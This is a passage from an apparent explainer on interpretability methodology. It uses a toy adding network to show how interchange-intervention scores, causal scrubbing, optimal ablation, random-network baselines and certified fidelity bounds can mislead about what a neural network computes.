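The output is now 12, as the right-first algorithm predicts. The algorithm's prediction is correct for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%, although the network never computes b + c. The map gets a from h₃, which the network ignores, and calculates T itself. The edited state is also one that the network produces naturally, on the input 1, 6, 5. Neither a distance measure nor Hidden-Pathway Contribution would flag this edit.

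No rotation can produce this edit exactly, but a linear map that also stretches and skews the state can. In a similar case from their work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights. The copy behaves identically on every input, but an alignment map can now link gender to the verb. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under edits doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

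Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, had already proved a much more general result. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
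4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the state determines the input, so the map can be defined using what the algorithm would do with that input. The third ensures that some state produces the required answer. Without h₃, the adding network would violate the second assumption. The inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 5 would both give the state (4, 5), although b + c is 8 for the first and 7 for the second, so no map could recover T.

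The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity result supports the second assumption. The third can fail in theory, because a model's output layer may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice. A better objection is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

### High accuracy on untrained networks

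Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. The first network they studied had three layers and performed the pair-comparison task on which Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS. When the map was a rotation, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network stored the two comparisons differently there. When the map was a ten-layer reversible neural network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map achieved an IIA above 80% even when the network being explained had random weights.

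They also used the indirect object task, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training.

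The untrained models don't solve the task, so these results go beyond the theorem. They create what the paper calls a dilemma, because allowing any map makes a perfect score meaningless, while allowing only linear maps could miss information that a model stores in a curved form, such as the loop of weekdays in Llama. Linear maps tracked the largest Pythia model's real ability more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. The adding network also shows that a linear map can mislead.

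### Generalisation as the answer

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and compares it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation are trivial. On this view, the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives real control over the output, but a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

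One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map had a low IIA. A test on new names would therefore have exposed the map, although a test on new sentences with familiar names did not. The reply's other claim, that even multilayered reversible networks failed to learn the required maps, fits only one algorithm in the experiments, which copied the first object and stayed near 50%. The learned maps worked well for the other algorithms.

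Testing generalisation is a good way to detect a map that has memorised its training data, but it can't detect every problem. The false map for the adding network works on all numbers. The disputed MLP direction in GPT-2 small also kept much of its effect on a new sentence template with new names.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed *causal scrubbing*, which replaces everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

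For the left-first algorithm and the input 1, 3, 5, the procedure works as follows:

1. Only the sum a + b should matter for h₁, so take h₁ from another input where that sum is 4, such as 2, 2, 9.
2. Only c should matter for h₂, so take h₂ from another input that ends in 5, such as 7, 0, 5.
3. Nothing about h₃ should matter, so take it from a random input, such as 8, 1, 3.

The new state is (4, 5, 8), and the output is still 9. To test the hypothesis that h₁ depends only on a, the researcher could take h₁ from the input 1, 8, 2, where it is 9. The output would then be 14, which counts against the hypothesis.

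Scrubbing tests everything the hypothesis leaves out together, whereas ablating components one at a time can miss redundant ones. Scrubbing is much worse at finding unnecessary detail in a hypothesis. A hypothesis that h₁ depends on the exact values of a and b would pass, because the researcher would only swap h₁ between inputs that share both digits. A hypothesis that the output depends on h₃ would pass for the same reason. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every detail matters is certain to pass, because the researcher replaces nothing. The right-first algorithm also passes if the researcher scrubs the translated coordinates.

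Scrubbing can also produce unnatural states. In (4, 5, 8), a is 8 but a + b is 4, which is impossible when a and b are digits. This is harmless here because nothing uses h₃. In a language model, a later component might respond to the mismatch and make a correct hypothesis look wrong.

### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation*, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, addresses a different problem. Replacing a component's output removes information, but it may also introduce misleading information that does further damage. Their method looks for the constant replacement that does the least damage:

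importance = min over c of (average loss with the component set to c) − original average loss

Suppose a component outputs 1, 1 and 7 on three prompts, and the loss is the distance between the value used and the correct one. Zero ablation gives an average loss of 3. Mean ablation, which uses the value 3, gives 2.67, and so does drawing a replacement at random from the three values. Setting the component to 1 gives 2, the lowest loss possible with a constant. Random replacement can't go lower, because its loss is an average of the losses from different constants.

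Optimal ablation reduces the risk of calling a component important just because the replacement was harmful, but it can make an important component look unimportant. In McGrath and colleagues' self-repair example, a component x produces the whole output, and a later component compensates when x is set to 0. Setting x to 0 therefore causes no loss, so optimal ablation would give x an importance of zero. The constant it selects may also be one that the component never outputs. Like DAS, optimal ablation selects an edit by its effect on the output, but it selects for small effects.

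### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain activity that predicted the emotional content, because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can fail in a similar way and recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks. The p-value is

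p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is about 0.048.

The paper's experiments use probes, not edits. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none reliably beat probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings (the initial token vectors) and survives the random layers.

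The choice of random network determines what the test measures. In an experiment on place names, researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only its later weights. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. It explained reliably more from the trained model's final layers, which suggests that training added spatial information beyond that in the embeddings.

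The same comparison would expose some misleading edits. An IIA of 100% on a trained Pythia model means little if untrained models also reach 100%. Makelov and colleagues used a random MLP for the same purpose. But this comparison can't rule out artefacts that depend on training. The false link between gender and verbs uses a direction that a trained model needs for real grammar, so linear edits to a random network probably wouldn't reproduce it.

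Beating random networks also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit reproduces every output when the other is set to 0, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" pass this test equally well. But setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which only an explanation that includes both units predicts.

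The paper recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence can't exclude and adding edits that distinguish between them. It acknowledges that in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which edits those will be.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues focus on how researchers word their conclusions. They ask researchers to specify the quantity that would answer their question, the edits that would measure it, and the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Under this standard, the evidence researchers need depends on what they claim.

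| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Refusal is readable from this layer | An accurate probe |
| Editing this layer changes refusal | Outputs with and without the edit, over many prompts |
| This component was necessary for refusing this prompt | The same prompt without the component, with a stated choice of what else stays fixed |
| This is *the* refusal mechanism | Evidence that excludes other mechanisms |
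| The model represents refusal along this direction | Effects that carry over to new kinds of prompts, are specific to refusal and combine predictably with other edits |

They regard the third kind of claim as especially hard to support. In a neural network, though, one more run is enough to get the result. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed, because an ablation's direct and total effects can differ.

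Joshi and colleagues surveyed published claims and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the wording and method of each. By these ratings, 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supports, or 47.0% without cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Seven language models rated the claims independently, and their agreement was only moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The ratings also put causal scrubbing in the same top category as proofs of uniqueness, which seems generous because scrubbing can't reject a hypothesis with too much detail.

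This standard catches overstated claims, but careful wording can't show whether a result is an artefact of the edit. For example, the claim "Editing this layer changes refusal on these prompts" is true even if the edit works through a hidden pathway.

### Error guarantees under repeated testing

Researchers often watch a score as results come in and stop once it looks convincing, which makes ordinary error margins too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The researcher specifies a mix of inputs, a mix of edits and a score between 0 and 1, and the method estimates the average score over those inputs and edits.

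For 2,000 tests planned in advance, a standard 95% margin is

√(log(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.030

If the researcher can stop at any time, the simplest valid margin is 0.070. A method that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about 0.005 in tests on GPT-2 small. Researchers can also concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original mix of edits.

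Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A smaller version kept the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose outputs varied most. Each test replaced the values of some of these units with their values on another image and checked whether the two networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being changed, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify agreement above 90%. At a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time, so a certificate for one mix of edits doesn't carry over to another.

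In the second experiment, which used the indirect object task, Asiaee copied the outputs of selected attention heads from clean runs of GPT-2 small into corrupted runs and measured how much of the logit difference this restored.

| Heads restored | Recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 | Samples to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

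All three sets pass, so the certificate can't be used to determine which one is the circuit. The set of three contains only name movers, whose clean outputs already depend on earlier heads that detected the repeated name. Restoring those outputs therefore brings back the answer without explaining how the model computed it.

The score also counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, so it would hide the excess that the whole-state check is designed to find. Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem, and that whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure is a separate problem.

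The right-first algorithm is a wrong explanation of the adding network, but with the map that calculates T, it never fails a test. After 299 successes in a planned run of 299 tests, a researcher could be 95% confident that its IIA was above 99%, because a true rate of 99% would produce such a run less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Further tests would increase the researcher's confidence without revealing the error.

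The researcher can expose the error by holding h₃ at 0 in both runs. The network still adds correctly, and swapping h₁ still gives the result that the left-first algorithm predicts, but swapping T now gives 15 instead of 12. If all digits are equally likely, the IIA of the right-first algorithm falls from 100% to 10%, because its prediction is right only when the two inputs share their first digit. In a language model, the researcher would first have to find the equivalent of h₃, and later layers might respond when it is held fixed.
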